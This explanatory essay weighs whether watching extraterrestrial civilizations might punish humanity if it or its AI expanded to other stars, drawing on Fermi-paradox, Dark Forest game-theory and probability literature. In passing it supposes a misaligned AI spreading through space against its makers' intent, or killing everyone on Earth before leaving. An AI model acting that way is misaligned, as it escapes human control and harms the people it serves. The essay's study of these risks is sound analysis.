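# How much weight AI strategy should give to possible retaliation by watching civilizations

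## What is the worry that watching civilizations might punish an expanding AI?

Some writers on the far future have suggested that older civilizations in the Galaxy may already be watching Earth, and that they might harm humanity if it, or an AI it had built, began to spread to other stars. Nobody has found evidence of such observers. The suggestion still matters for what AI researchers should build and whether humanity should spread into space, because humanity could lose everything.

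A *watching civilization*, or watcher, is an advanced extraterrestrial civilization, or its machines, that observes Earth without making itself clearly known. *Expansion* means spreading from Earth to other star systems and taking their matter and energy. The *retaliation risk* is the added probability that watchers harm humanity because humanity, or an AI it made, expands. This risk includes strikes made before any expansion, so the word "retaliation" is slightly too narrow.

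### The silent Galaxy

The idea grew out of the Fermi paradox. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?*, describe the paradox as a mismatch between many people's expectation that advanced technological life is common and the absence of any sign of it. The Galaxy's age makes that absence puzzling. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) gives Hart's 1975 estimate that a civilization could colonize the Galaxy, in person or by probe, in 1 million to 100 million years. Earth has had roughly its present mass for billions of years, so a civilization with a modest head start on ours has had time to arrive.

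After reviewing the proposed answers, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch think only two remain plausible: technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding. The second answer goes back to John Ball, who proposed in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that other civilizations have set humanity aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". Ball also predicted that humanity will never find them, because they do not want to be found and have the technology to ensure it (quoted in Nielsen, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, 2015). The sky would look the same if nobody were there, so its silence is not evidence for a zoo over an empty Galaxy. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch, however, think that continued exploration might let humanity tell the two apart within half a century.

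If many civilizations could reach Earth and none has shown itself, then either they all happen to agree to leave it alone or someone makes the others comply. A civilization that polices its neighbours might also have rules for Earth's inhabitants, but this is a guess, and one could also guess the opposite. Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, argues that civilizations keeping Earth as a zoo would probably prevent some catastrophes, which would raise humanity's chances of survival.

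### Why expansion would probably mean AI

The usual proposal for settling the Galaxy is to send self-replicating probes, since human crews are unlikely to do it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) defines such a probe as a machine that can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. According to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), Bracewell discussed contact through interstellar probes in 1960, and in 1980 Freitas and Tipler extended the idea to probes that copy themselves until they saturate the Galaxy.

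Ivliev, an independent researcher, argues in the preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) that machines can travel between stars more easily than living colonists. A colony needs life support, medicine, heavy shielding and a society that holds together for the whole trip. A machine can be small and slow, lie dormant for ages, and fail often if its builders launch plenty of others. Ivliev's example, a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light, has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. That is roughly half a day's output from a large power station, excluding launch losses and the means of stopping at the destination. The probe would cross the disk of the Galaxy in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

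Such machines would need an AI on board to choose the landing site, run the factory and repair what breaks. The nearest star is more than four light-years away, so a probe there that asked Earth for instructions would wait over eight years for an answer. The same reasoning applies to any other civilization's expansion, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) raises the possibility that long-lived species pass from biological to machine intelligence, so the watchers, if there are any, may well be machines too.

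There is a good case that AI is the most likely means of expansion, but it is much less clear how soon Earth could launch anything of the kind. Epoch AI quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two, and cites Armstrong and Sandberg's argument that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonize the entire reachable universe. But Epoch AI also says in the same essay that almost nobody has worked out how hard these machines would be to develop, even for a very capable AI.

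People might send AI out into space, or an AI might spread on its own because its makers had failed at *alignment*, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. An observer a thousand light-years away might have trouble telling which had happened.

*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* reports that Sagan and Newman, in a 1983 reply to Tipler, argued that nobody would build self-replicating probes because they would be inherently dangerous and uncontrollable. Sagan and Newman meant this to explain why no probes have arrived, but a civilization that shared their opinion would also have a motive to stop anyone who built them anyway.

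### A strike to protect others

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) contains the clearest early statement of the argument. The paper surveys the ways contact could go, from a friendly exchange of mathematics to an accidental plague. It adds a case with unselfish aliens to the familiar frightening scenarios, in which selfish aliens want something from Earth.

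Baum and colleagues call an ethic *universalist* if it values something, such as a life, equally regardless of which civilization has it. Suppose that a universalist civilization values civilizations themselves, either their number or their diversity. Other things equal, it wants humanity to survive. But it may look at humanity's rapid growth on Earth and the species this growth has wiped out, and expect the same behaviour on a larger scale to wipe out other civilizations. It would prefer that humanity change, but if it doubts that humanity can, its ethics may favour destroying one civilization to protect several. It would also have reason to act soon, because a civilization probably becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Baum and colleagues think that humanity's growth may only now be becoming noticeable to others, since greenhouse gases change the atmosphere and therefore the spectrum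 of light that a distant telescope would receive.

Some humans already hold a similar ethic. Baum and colleagues point out that some writers who place intrinsic value on ecosystems have argued that the Earth would be better off with far fewer people or none. If humans can conclude this about their own species, another civilization could too.

The paper calls the likelihood of this scenario "difficult to estimate" and assigns no probability to it or to any other, but says it should at a minimum give humanity pause. It also warns that the large number of harmful scenarios in its survey does not make harm likely. One reason it gives for optimism is that if fast exponential growth cannot last on a galactic scale, the civilizations still in existence will mostly be ones that learned to live within their means, and these have little need of anyone else's planet. This argument is less reassuring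 about universalists than about conquerors, because universalists never wanted the planet and may see fast growth as something to stop.

In their survey, Baum and colleagues advise humanity to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. They take this as a reason to limit growth and cut greenhouse emissions, though they concede that there may be much stronger reasons to cut emissions, unrelated to extraterrestrials.

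The expander in this scenario is humanity, and AI plays no part in it. The survey discusses AI elsewhere, in a case where an alien civilization loses control of an AI, or of its self-replicating probes, and the result destroys its neighbours. Turchin instead considers an AI built on Earth, which, friendly or not, could start a wave of expansion that kills other civilizations or keeps them from ever arising. Hidden alien machines protecting their own region would therefore have to prevent humanity from creating a self-improving AI, and they might wait for humanity to cross some unknown threshold before attacking. Turchin presents this as one of many possibilities, and cites an analysis in which Sandberg and Armstrong judged such lurking attackers unlikely.

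### Bostrom's cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument that does not involve a strike. His draft outline *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) uses the term *cosmic host* for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of existence. The host could be galactic civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a computer simulation in which humanity lives, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists because any of several possibilities would supply one. For example, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations. He relies little on other civilizations in the observable universe, whose existence he calls "arguably not even likely".

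The members of a host might have arrived at norms among themselves, much as states have the Geneva Convention. Bostrom argues that humanity would then have a *prudential* reason to respect those norms, because how well things go for humanity may depend on whether it conforms to them. Its conduct could matter directly, if it eventually meets an older civilization. It could also matter indirectly, because the host might predict how humanity or its AI behaves here and, without needing to send anything to Earth, act on that prediction in places it controls that humanity or its AI cares about.

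Bostrom adds moral reasons. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, a passenger has some reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to have his way. And if there are moral truths, far more capable minds may be better placed to discover them. Bostrom concludes that humanity should design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen", one that is broadly cooperative and respects the host's norms. Those norms might let it use some resources for its own purposes. He also suspects that the host may want superintelligence built without long delay, so deferring to the host may not mean holding off on building it.

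Besides the risk of retaliation, Bostrom's prudential reason covers lost trade, lost goodwill and anything else a host might withhold. It would hold even if there were no watcher within a billion light-years. It therefore doesn't support the claim that anyone nearby is preparing to attack, and a person can accept his whole argument while putting the probability of a strike near zero.

### Punishment, pre-emption and enforcement

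Watching civilizations might attack for any of several reasons, and the reason affects both when they would attack and what humanity could do to avoid it.

*Punishment* is harm in return for something already done. A watching civilization would punish an AI after it had begun to expand, and perhaps after the expansion had hurt somebody. The watcher might think the punishment was deserved, or might want other young civilizations to see it. No watcher has told humanity of any penalty, so the threat can deter humanity only to the extent that people guess there might be one.

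*Pre-emption* is harm intended to prevent what the victim would otherwise do. Baum and colleagues describe a strike of this type. It requires only a forecast, not an offence or a law, and it comes before the victim acts. The Dark Forest argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, is a selfish version, in which any civilization that detects another should hide from it or destroy it. Because a pre-emptive watcher judges by signs, good conduct later would not help a civilization whose atmosphere had already convinced the watcher that it was a threat.

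With *enforcement*, the watcher uses force to uphold a standing rule. This motive is closest to Bostrom's norms, although he doesn't predict force. Enforcement need not be lethal. A watcher that forbids self-replicating probes could destroy the probes or confine humanity to the Solar System, and leave it otherwise unharmed. Against this motive, compliance would protect humanity if someone could work out the rule.

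The three can overlap, as in human law, where a prison sentence punishes a thief, keeps him from stealing again and upholds the rule against theft. But they call for different precautions. Keeping a low profile might help against pre-emption, while building an AI that respects other civilizations' claims would help more against enforcement.

### The argument in premises

Nobody quoted so far states the whole argument in one place. Put together, it runs as follows.

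1. Watchers exist.
2. They can reach humanity, and are strong enough to do it serious harm.
3. They would harm an expander, rather than ignore it, warn it or contain it.
4. They would hold the civilization of origin answerable for what its AI does.
5. Humanity's present choices alter the outcome.
6. The loss would be vast.

If the first premise is true, the second follows fairly easily. Baum and colleagues point out that humanity has had radio for only about a century, so any other civilization is likely to be much older and correspondingly stronger, and that one able to cross interstellar space is already ahead of humanity. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) makes the similar point that a civilization in this Galaxy only modestly more advanced than humanity would probably have known about life on Earth long enough to have reached it.

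The fourth premise has had the least attention, partly because humans do the expanding in the original scenario, so there is no separate question of whether retaliation would extend to them. That question arises when an AI does the expanding, because a watcher could destroy every probe and leave Earth alone. It might attack Earth anyway because it blames humanity for the AI, or because it expects the planet that launched one such AI to launch another. If a misaligned AI has killed everyone on Earth before it leaves, retaliation does humanity no further harm. The retaliation risk therefore adds to the danger of misaligned AI only in futures where people survive the AI and then suffer for what it did.

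The fifth premise can fail even if watchers are real and hostile. They may already have made up their minds from what they see. Or expansion may be so far off that later generations, with better telescopes and advice, will settle the question whatever anyone does now. The best reason to think present choices matter is that the first very capable AI systems might set the course of expansion before anyone can reconsider.

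### Expected value, and the decision at issue

People usually weigh an unlikely disaster by *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For a precaution against retaliation, the expected benefit simplifies to *q* × *d* × *L*, where *q* is the probability that the first four premises are all true, *d* is the fraction of the danger that the precaution removes, and *L* is the size of the loss. On this measure, the precaution is worth taking if its expected benefit exceeds the value lost by taking it. *q* is itself the product of the chance that watchers exist, the chance that they can reach humanity if they exist, and so on through the fourth premise.

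Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four premises has a one-in-ten chance of being true, given the ones before it, so that *q* is one in 10,000. If a precaution removes a tenth of the danger, and we count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, its expected benefit is 80,000 lives, which would justify a good deal of trouble and expense. If each of the four premises instead has a one-in-a-hundred chance, *q* drops to one in 100 million and the expected benefit to 8 lives. Nothing known about extraterrestrials rules out either set of figures, and if *L* also includes everyone who might live in the future, even the second set can give an enormous expected benefit.

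The risk of retaliation could affect two decisions. The first is whether alignment researchers should work on AI that would defer to other civilizations, or that would not expand without permission, when they could spend the same effort on making AI do what people intend. The second is whether to permit, delay or forbid the launch of self-replicating machines, which governments and companies will at some point have to decide. The risk might be a reason for *restraint*, which means forgoing expansion for a time, until some condition is met, or for good. A person might think the risk irrelevant to alignment research and still want a rule against launching probes in the next century.

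The *weight* of the risk, in either part, is how far it should change a choice that would otherwise be made for other reasons. In the example of greenhouse emissions it changes nothing, since people who cut emissions for the sake of the climate will cut them anyway. The risk would have a little weight if it could settle a choice between two otherwise equally good plans, more if it could justify an easy precaution that nobody would take for other reasons, and a great deal if it could justify giving up expansion to other stars.

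## How likely is it that anyone is watching and would strike?

The expected benefit of a precaution against retaliation depends on *q*, the probability that watchers exist, can reach humanity, would harm an expander and would hold its home planet responsible. Nobody can measure *q*, but a few writers have estimated the probability that watchers exist, and many more have used game theory to study whether a civilization would attack another that it found.

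### Is there anyone else?

The argument that other civilizations exist usually starts from the number of planets. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) cites estimates of about 20 billion billion rocky planets around Sun-like stars and another 700 billion billion around red dwarfs. He points out that if intelligent life arose on only 1% of them, the universe would hold billions of civilizations. Astronomers have good evidence for the planet counts, but nobody has any for the 1%. If the chance per planet were one in 10³⁰, humanity would almost certainly be alone in the observable universe. Earth is the only planet known to have intelligent life, and humanity would have found itself on such a planet whether they were common or rare.

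Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), show how badly a single best guess can mislead here. They use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying factors such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts, and how long a civilization sends out signals. Instead of entering one number for each factor, as most people who use the equation do, they enter a range of values with a probability for each.

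"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example with a galaxy of 100 billion stars, where the chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The average value of each factor is 0.1, so the average product is one in a billion and the expected number of civilizations is 100. But if the nine factors are drawn at random repeatedly, about one draw in five gives an empty galaxy. A few small factors are enough to make the product tiny, while some draws give very crowded galaxies that raise the average.

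The actual uncertainty about the origin of life spans many orders of magnitude, so the effect is much larger than in the toy example. Given that astronomers have detected no other civilizations, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the probability that humanity is alone at 53% to 99.6% for the Galaxy and 39% to 85% for the observable universe.

The width of those ranges depends largely on how strongly one takes the silence as evidence that no one is there. A civilization that spread openly would be hard to miss, so the silence is strong evidence against one. Watchers who hide would leave the sky as quiet as if they did not exist, so the lower figures are a better guide for them. The chance that the Galaxy holds another civilization is then close to even, though that civilization might be on the far side and never have noticed Earth.

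### The argument from humanity's early arrival

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and colleagues start from how early humanity appeared. They assume that intelligent life has to pass several unlikely steps, each of which usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet has passed *n* such steps by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ, so most civilizations should appear late and on long-lived planets. Small stars will shine for trillions of years, but humanity appeared only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

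Hanson and colleagues explain why humanity appeared so early by proposing that some civilizations, which they call *grabby*, spread fast, last a very long time, visibly alter the regions they hold and stop new civilizations from arising there. Any civilization that arises independently must do so before grabby ones fill the universe, so humanity's early date is not surprising. When Hanson and colleagues fit the model to that date, they find that humanity's descendants would first meet a grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The model also implies that if at least about one civilization in 10,000 turns grabby, we should not expect the Galaxy to have held even one other civilization before ours, because a grabby one would probably have arrived by now.

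Inferring from humanity's earliness that grabby civilizations exist resembles the Doomsday argument, which infers that humanity will end soon from a person's having been born fairly early among all possible humans. Philosophers have objected that both inferences depend on a prior probability that is hard to set. Suppose that 1,000 civilizations will ever arise if grabby ones take over, and a million if they do not. Humanity is certain to be among the first 1,000 in the first case and has a one in 1,000 chance of it in the second, so its earliness favours a takeover by a factor of 1,000. But the probability of a takeover also depends on how likely it was before taking the date into account. Estimating that means imagining someone who knows all of physics and cosmology but has no idea when they live. Nobody has ever been in that position, and it is hard to say what such a person ought to believe.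 If they gave a takeover odds of one in a million, the factor of 1,000 would raise those odds only to about one in 1,000.

The date of humanity's appearance can even be evidence against grabby civilizations. If such civilizations are going to hold the universe for trillions of years, nearly all the intelligent beings who ever live will belong to one. Humans don't, which is more surprising if such civilizations are on their way than if they aren't.

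The grabby civilizations model describes conspicuous civilizations that tolerate no newcomers, whereas a watcher hides and has let humanity arise. A civilization could also spread fast without dramatically changing the regions it occupied, since such changes might make it look like a monopolist and invite an attack. So the model counts against watchers only indirectly, on the assumption that if quiet civilizations were common enough for one to be near Earth, some would have become loud and humanity would see the results.

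### Vinding's estimate, step by step

*Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, by the writer Magnus Vinding, gives the most explicit estimate of how likely it is that watchers exist. Vinding uses "near aliens" to mean advanced aliens, or their machines, on or around Earth. He warns that his numbers are loose and that he would not defend any of them very hard.

He begins with a 10% probability that at least one civilization could have reached Earth by now if it had chosen to. He considers the usual arguments for a much lower figure inadequate for several reasons. The Galaxy may have 300 million habitable planets, and the 67,500 or so large galaxies within 300 million light-years may have 20 trillion. Life elsewhere in the Galaxy might share an origin with life on Earth, so we could have neighbours even if the universe is mostly lifeless. And light from distant galaxies is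 hundreds of millions of years old, so a civilization that set out from one of them could arrive here before any sign of its activity at home did.

If some civilization could have come, Vinding thinks there is a 10% probability that it has a presence around Earth now. His main reason is that the evolution of life on another planet would be valuable to study, particularly for a civilization that expects to meet other expanders and wants to know what they will be like. As a check, he asks how likely humanity would be to send and maintain probes around living planets if it could, and finds 10% reasonable. Multiplying this by the probability that some civilization could have come gives a *prior*, the probability before looking for traces on and around Earth, of 1%.

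Next come the traces. If watchers were present, Vinding would give a 60% chance that they were plainly visible, a 30% chance that people saw them now and then, and a 10% chance that they left no trace at all. If no watchers were present, he would give a 98% chance of seeing nothing truly unusual. Suppose that people have in fact seen nothing truly unusual. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that watchers are present anyway, by dividing the chance of "present and no trace" by the total chance of "no trace":

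(0.10 × 0.01) ÷ (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.001 ÷ 0.9712 ≈ 0.00103

The absence of traces lowers the prior only by a factor of nearly ten, to about 0.1% (one in 970), because Vinding thinks watchers would have a one-in-ten chance of staying completely hidden.

If we accept Vinding's figures for visibility, the final probability therefore depends almost entirely on the prior, and he allows that a prior "even a few orders of magnitude lower" than his could be defensible. When the prior is small, making it a hundred times lower makes the final probability about a hundred times lower. The table shows the calculation for his own prior and for priors two and three orders of magnitude below it. The last column replaces "no trace" with his other case, in which people have occasionally seen truly unusual craft. For that case he uses the 30% chance given above and a 1.5% chance that such sightings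 would occur without any aliens.

| Prior | Watchers present, if people have seen no trace | Watchers present, if people have seen truly unusual craft |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 970 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Vinding leans toward the last column. In the Nimitz incident, American naval personnel reported an object with remarkable abilities, which he finds hard to explain as a bird, balloon or drone. But the size of the jump depends on his 1.5% estimate of the chance that such reports would appear in a world without aliens. If secret aircraft, faulty sensors and honest mistakes would produce equally puzzling reports 30% of the time in such a world, the reports are no evidence and the prior doesn't change. Given how many people watch the sky and how many instruments they use, 1.5% looks low. The "no trace" column is safer to reason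 from, and using it doesn't require settling what the pilots saw.

Even so, the chance that we are being watched could be higher than one in 970, because the estimate covers only aliens on or around Earth and leaves out a civilization that observes from its own system with very large telescopes. But the estimate also counts watchers whether or not they are hostile. On Vinding's account, the most likely watcher is a kind of naturalist, and nothing in the calculation implies that it is dangerous.

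### The Dark Forest argument

The best-known reason to expect danger is the Dark Forest argument. In Liu's novel it begins with two axioms: survival is a civilization's first need, and civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays fixed. The argument depends mostly on two further ideas. The first is that across interstellar distances no civilization can be sure of another's intentions, or of what the other believes about its own, so each side's suspicion feeds the other's. The second is that a backward civilization may advance so quickly that it overtakes its neighbours before they can exchange messages. A prudent civilization therefore hides, and attacks any other civilization it finds.

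Naudé turns this into a game, adapted from Yasser (2020). Earth either broadcasts a signal or keeps silent. A civilization that Earth knows nothing about, at the neighbouring star Proxima Centauri, will hear any broadcast and can then reply, say nothing or strike. A strike destroys Earth and gains the attacker the value of averting a future attack by Earth. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. Solving the game backwards from the last move shows that the civilization will strike if it hears Earth, because it prefers a gain to zero. Earth foresees this and keeps silent.

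Those zeros include the payoff for peaceful contact. Since Earth gains nothing in the model from meeting a friendly civilization, silence is at least as good as broadcasting, however unlikely a strike is and however large or small the loss from Earth's destruction. Suppose instead that friendly contact has value *G*, destruction is a loss of *L*, and a broadcast leads to a strike with probability *p*. Broadcasting is then better when *p* is less than *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If *G* is a hundredth of *L*, Earth should broadcast as long as it thinks the chance of a strike is below about 1%. Silence would be best at every probability above zero only if the loss were infinite.

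The attacker's choice is just as lopsided, because the game assumes that a strike takes nothing from its payoff, always succeeds and has no witnesses. Naudé mentions that a civilization might hesitate to strike for fear of revealing its position, but the payoffs include no penalty for this. Any penalty larger than the gain from striking would reverse the result. In a second game, the alien civilization knows about Earth and strikes first because it fears that Earth will strike otherwise. But this game assumes that Earth could destroy a civilization that, in the scenario of watchers, is probably millions of years older than ours.

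*Dark Forest Theory*, a 2026 post by the blogger changkun with computer-checked proofs, makes the argument's assumptions explicit and finds that hiding is much easier to justify than striking. If some civilizations are hostile and broadcasting makes detection more likely, a large enough potential loss makes hiding the better choice. But the novel's two axioms don't imply that civilizations should strike, since two civilizations could satisfy both axioms and still keep the peace if they could verify each other's intentions, rely on an enforceable treaty, or defend themselves well enough to make a first strike pointless.

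When none of these holds, the choice depends on how often strikes succeed. Suppose a strike by either side succeeds with probability *s*, the other side will strike with probability *r*, the loss from being destroyed is *M*, and the loss from launching a strike is *K*. A civilization that waits is destroyed if the other side strikes and succeeds, so its expected loss is *rsM*. A civilization that attacks loses *K*, and if its strike fails, the victim strikes back and may succeed, so its expected loss is (1 − *s*)*sM* + *K*. When *M* is much larger than *K*, attacking is better if *r* is greater than about 1 − *s*. If strikes succeed 90% of the time, a civilization should attack if it thinks the other side is more than 10% likely to strike. If they succeed half the time, that threshold rises to 50%.

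This also limits the chain of suspicion. In popular versions of the argument, we fear that they might attack, then that they might attack because they fear we will, and so on until an attack is certain. changkun shows that this conclusion depends on a hidden assumption about how readily frightened civilizations strike. If all civilizations strike at the same level of fear, and the chance that the other side is hostile from the start is below that level, the chain stops at once because no peaceful civilization attacks and each knows that the others won't.

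changkun gives both sides the same *s*, which suits two equals in the dark but not an ancient watcher and twenty-first-century Earth. Let the watcher's strike succeed with probability *s* and Earth's with a much smaller probability *h*. Waiting then costs the watcher *rhM*, and attacking costs it (1 − *s*)*hM* + *K*. Everything that speaks for a strike now has *h* in it, and *K* does not. As *h* shrinks, a point comes at which attacking is a waste of effort, unless the watcher puts such an enormous value on its own survival that the slightest danger outweighs every cost. The superiority that would let watchers destroy humanity also gives them little to fear from it. A strike becomes attractive again only if they expect *h* to grow, and expansion is one of the things that would make it grow.

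### Would decent civilizations strike?

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, in *A game of stars* (2018), reach a gloomier conclusion by applying a two-player game between the United States and the Soviet Union to first contact. Each side does best if both keep the peace, but each may attack because it fears that the other is about to, which game theorists call a *Hobbesian trap*. War is the game's *risk-dominant* outcome, meaning that attacking is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold back. They reason that attacking first would also be humanity's risk-dominant strategy, because humans could not communicate with the aliens to ease tensions. They add that it "might be premature" to conclude that humanity ought to strike first.

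The superpowers spent four decades in that situation without a nuclear war, so a risk-dominant outcome won't necessarily happen. But they had diplomats and a direct line between their capitals, which civilizations making first contact would lack.

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates the trap with two civilizations. Both develop along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as they near a limit. Each can hide, attack or do nothing, and a civilization that attacks a weaker one within its range destroys it. A destroyed civilization scores −1. A selfish civilization loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one loses 0.1 because it puts some value on the other's existence.

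Kuusela and Roy model a stronger civilization that may soon fall behind a weaker one. If both are selfish, the stronger one always attacks. If both are weakly universalist, each knows this about the other, and the stronger one takes account of how the weaker one reasons, it never attacks. But if each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is selfish, the stronger one attacks in up to about 23% of runs, when it thinks the other is likely to overtake it. The margin of error is almost 25 percentage points either way, so the exact figure means little, but the direction makes sense. A civilization that would rather not kill may still do so because it cannot tell whether its neighbour is equally reluctant, so even if older civilizations are kind, they may attack.

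The simulation assumes that each civilization knows where the other is, that attacks arrive instantly, and that nobody else is involved, which may not hold for watchers. The attack also depends on the chance of falling behind. A civilization millions of years old may have learned most of what there is to learn about physics and engineering, in which case humanity could catch up with it but never overtake it. Humanity's AI might close the gap quickly, and the watcher might mind having an equal, but this is a weaker motive to attack than the risk of falling behind.

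### Strikes before an unseen audience

All of these games have two players, but a real attacker could not be sure that there were only two. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) argues that humanity would therefore not need to strike first if it detected a civilization nearby. On this account, humanity should infer that there were many more civilizations it had not detected, and that something was keeping them from attacking one another, since humanity would still be unharmed. The civilization it had found would then probably not strike either.

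The argument works at least as well from the watchers' side. A watcher knows of itself and of humanity, so it has better evidence than humanity does that civilizations are common, and similar grounds for thinking that something restrains them. But Jebari and Asker leave open what restrains them. If it is a rule that older civilizations enforce, they might enforce it against civilizations that expand. The rule that protects Earth while humanity stays quiet would then put humanity in danger if it spread.

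Korhonen (2013) gives a more concrete reason not to attack. An attacker avoids punishment only if it identifies its target correctly, hits it, destroys it completely, and has no unseen neighbour who objects to the attack. If it is 95% sure of each, its chance of avoiding punishment is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of being punished. Few civilizations that cared above all about survival would accept that risk merely to remove a distant threat.

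Harvey Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) tries to specify exactly how much unseen parties matter. It examines sixteen treatments of whether one agent should strike another first, and finds that ten assume a known set of players. But Dam did not pick the sixteen by any rule, and seven of the ten are works on human conflict, where it is often sensible to assume that everyone knows who is involved. Of the nine works about civilizations in space, only three assume a known set throughout.

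In Dam's own model, an agent wants to survive as long as possible and has found another agent nearby. It can strike, collaborate or do neither, but it can never be certain that it knows of every other agent. One it doesn't know of might attack it, help it, or attack the agent it has found. Suppose that striking would be best if no unseen agent did anything. How likely would such interference have to be before the advice to strike no longer holds?

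The threshold for the probability that someone is watching and would strike is *m* ÷ (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)). Here *m* is the extra time that striking would gain if no unseen agent acted, *a* is the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks, and *n* is the number of steps after the first. Unseen agents could shift the comparison away from striking by at most *a*(*n* − 1). In Dam's main example, the neighbour is a known aggressor that attacks at every step after the first, and each attack kills with 99% probability. Striking it succeeds 90% of the time, and *a* is 0.9. With two steps after the first (*n* = 2), an agent that strikes is present for an average of 2.63 steps, and an agent that does nothing for 1.91. This makes *m* 0.722 and *a*(*n* − 1) 0.9, so the threshold is 0.722 ÷ 1.622, or 0.445.

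If the agent thinks the chance that an unseen party will act is at most 0.445, it should strike, whatever else it believes about unseen parties. Above 0.445, the best choice depends on those other beliefs. The threshold falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over two hundred. A long-lived civilization that sees a 4% chance of unseen parties acting therefore needs further assumptions about them to justify striking, even against a neighbour that is certain to attack.

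Much of the fall to 0.039 comes from the assumption that an unseen party might help the agent so effectively that it becomes nearly immune to accidents. If Dam rules out help, the threshold over two hundred steps returns to 0.474. Distance also favours the attacker. Over six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if the agent can assume that no unseen party is close enough to respond before the fifth step.

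Unseen parties can also make a strike more attractive. In one of Dam's examples, an agent that strikes reveals itself to a weak enemy, which attacks it at once. A strong enemy, now less sure of finding the agent alive, uses its only attack elsewhere. The agent can expect to be present for 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes and for 1.97 if it doesn't. The example is contrived, but it shows why Dam recommends neither striking nor holding back. His result refutes the claim that any rational civilization must shoot, which is what makes the Dark Forest argument frightening, but it doesn't show that a strike is unlikely.

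A larger number of civilizations could also increase the danger. *Game theory narratives of the Three-Body trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) treats the destruction of a discovered planet as a volunteer's dilemma, in which every player wants the planet destroyed but would rather someone else did it. As the number of players grows, each becomes less likely to act, but the probability that at least one acts approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of striking and *v* is the value of the planet's destruction. If the cost is a fifth of the value, the planet's chance of surviving approaches 20%. This assumes that every civilization wants the planet destroyed. If most would rather see it survive, the calculation no longer applies.

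### Why has nobody struck yet?

Humanity's survival so far is the closest thing to evidence about what watchers would do. Vinding doubts that they would study humanity mainly to stop it from becoming a threat, since civilizations with that aim would presumably have acted long ago. A few million hominids with stone tools would have been easier to remove than eight billion people with rockets and nuclear weapons.

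If watchers have been near Earth for any length of time, they are not hunters who shoot whatever they find, which is a strong point against the Dark Forest in particular. Such hunters could still exist farther away, and a civilization 200 light-years off will not receive Earth's early radio broadcasts until next century. But Vinding's estimate concerns watchers who are already here, and he has good reason to think that they mainly want to learn. Killing humanity would prevent them from seeing how it turns out. He suggests that they might even intervene occasionally to keep humanity from destroying itself.

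But they may be waiting for humanity to expand. Vinding grants that watchers could want both to learn and to keep humanity from colonizing space. A watcher with both aims would wait as long as it safely could, and it would lose little by doing so, because a species on one planet, with a negligible *h*, is no danger to it. Self-replicating probes would change that, and they would soon be too scattered to destroy, so a watcher that meant to act would want to do so around the time of the first launch. This is consistent with Turchin's suggestion that hidden machines might attack when humanity crosses some unknown threshold.

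The reply is coherent, but it requires an unusual watcher, one relaxed enough to let humanity develop radio, spaceflight and nuclear weapons, yet alarmed enough by the first probes to attack the planet that sent them. A watcher that feared sudden technological progress would have acted earlier, especially with an AI involved. One that was confident enough to wait, and able to strike Earth at the moment of launch, could very probably destroy the probes instead, or make itself known and tell humanity to stop. It might still retaliate if it thought humanity would only try again, or if it had bound itself to a fixed penalty, but retaliation is one of several possible outcomes of a scenario that is itself improbable.

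### An illustrative product

Getting a single probability requires multiplying a weak estimate by two guesses. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

Take Vinding's probability that watchers are near Earth, given no trace of them, as 0.001, and let the probability that such watchers would punish humanity for expansion be between 0.01 and 0.1. To do so, they would have to be able to inflict harm, prefer it to a warning or a blockade, and be willing to hold humanity answerable for what its AI does. The product of these two probabilities, *q*, is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Let the probability that restraint would avert the harm be between 0.1 and 0.5. Restraint would fail if the watchers had already decided, or if some people launched probes anyway.

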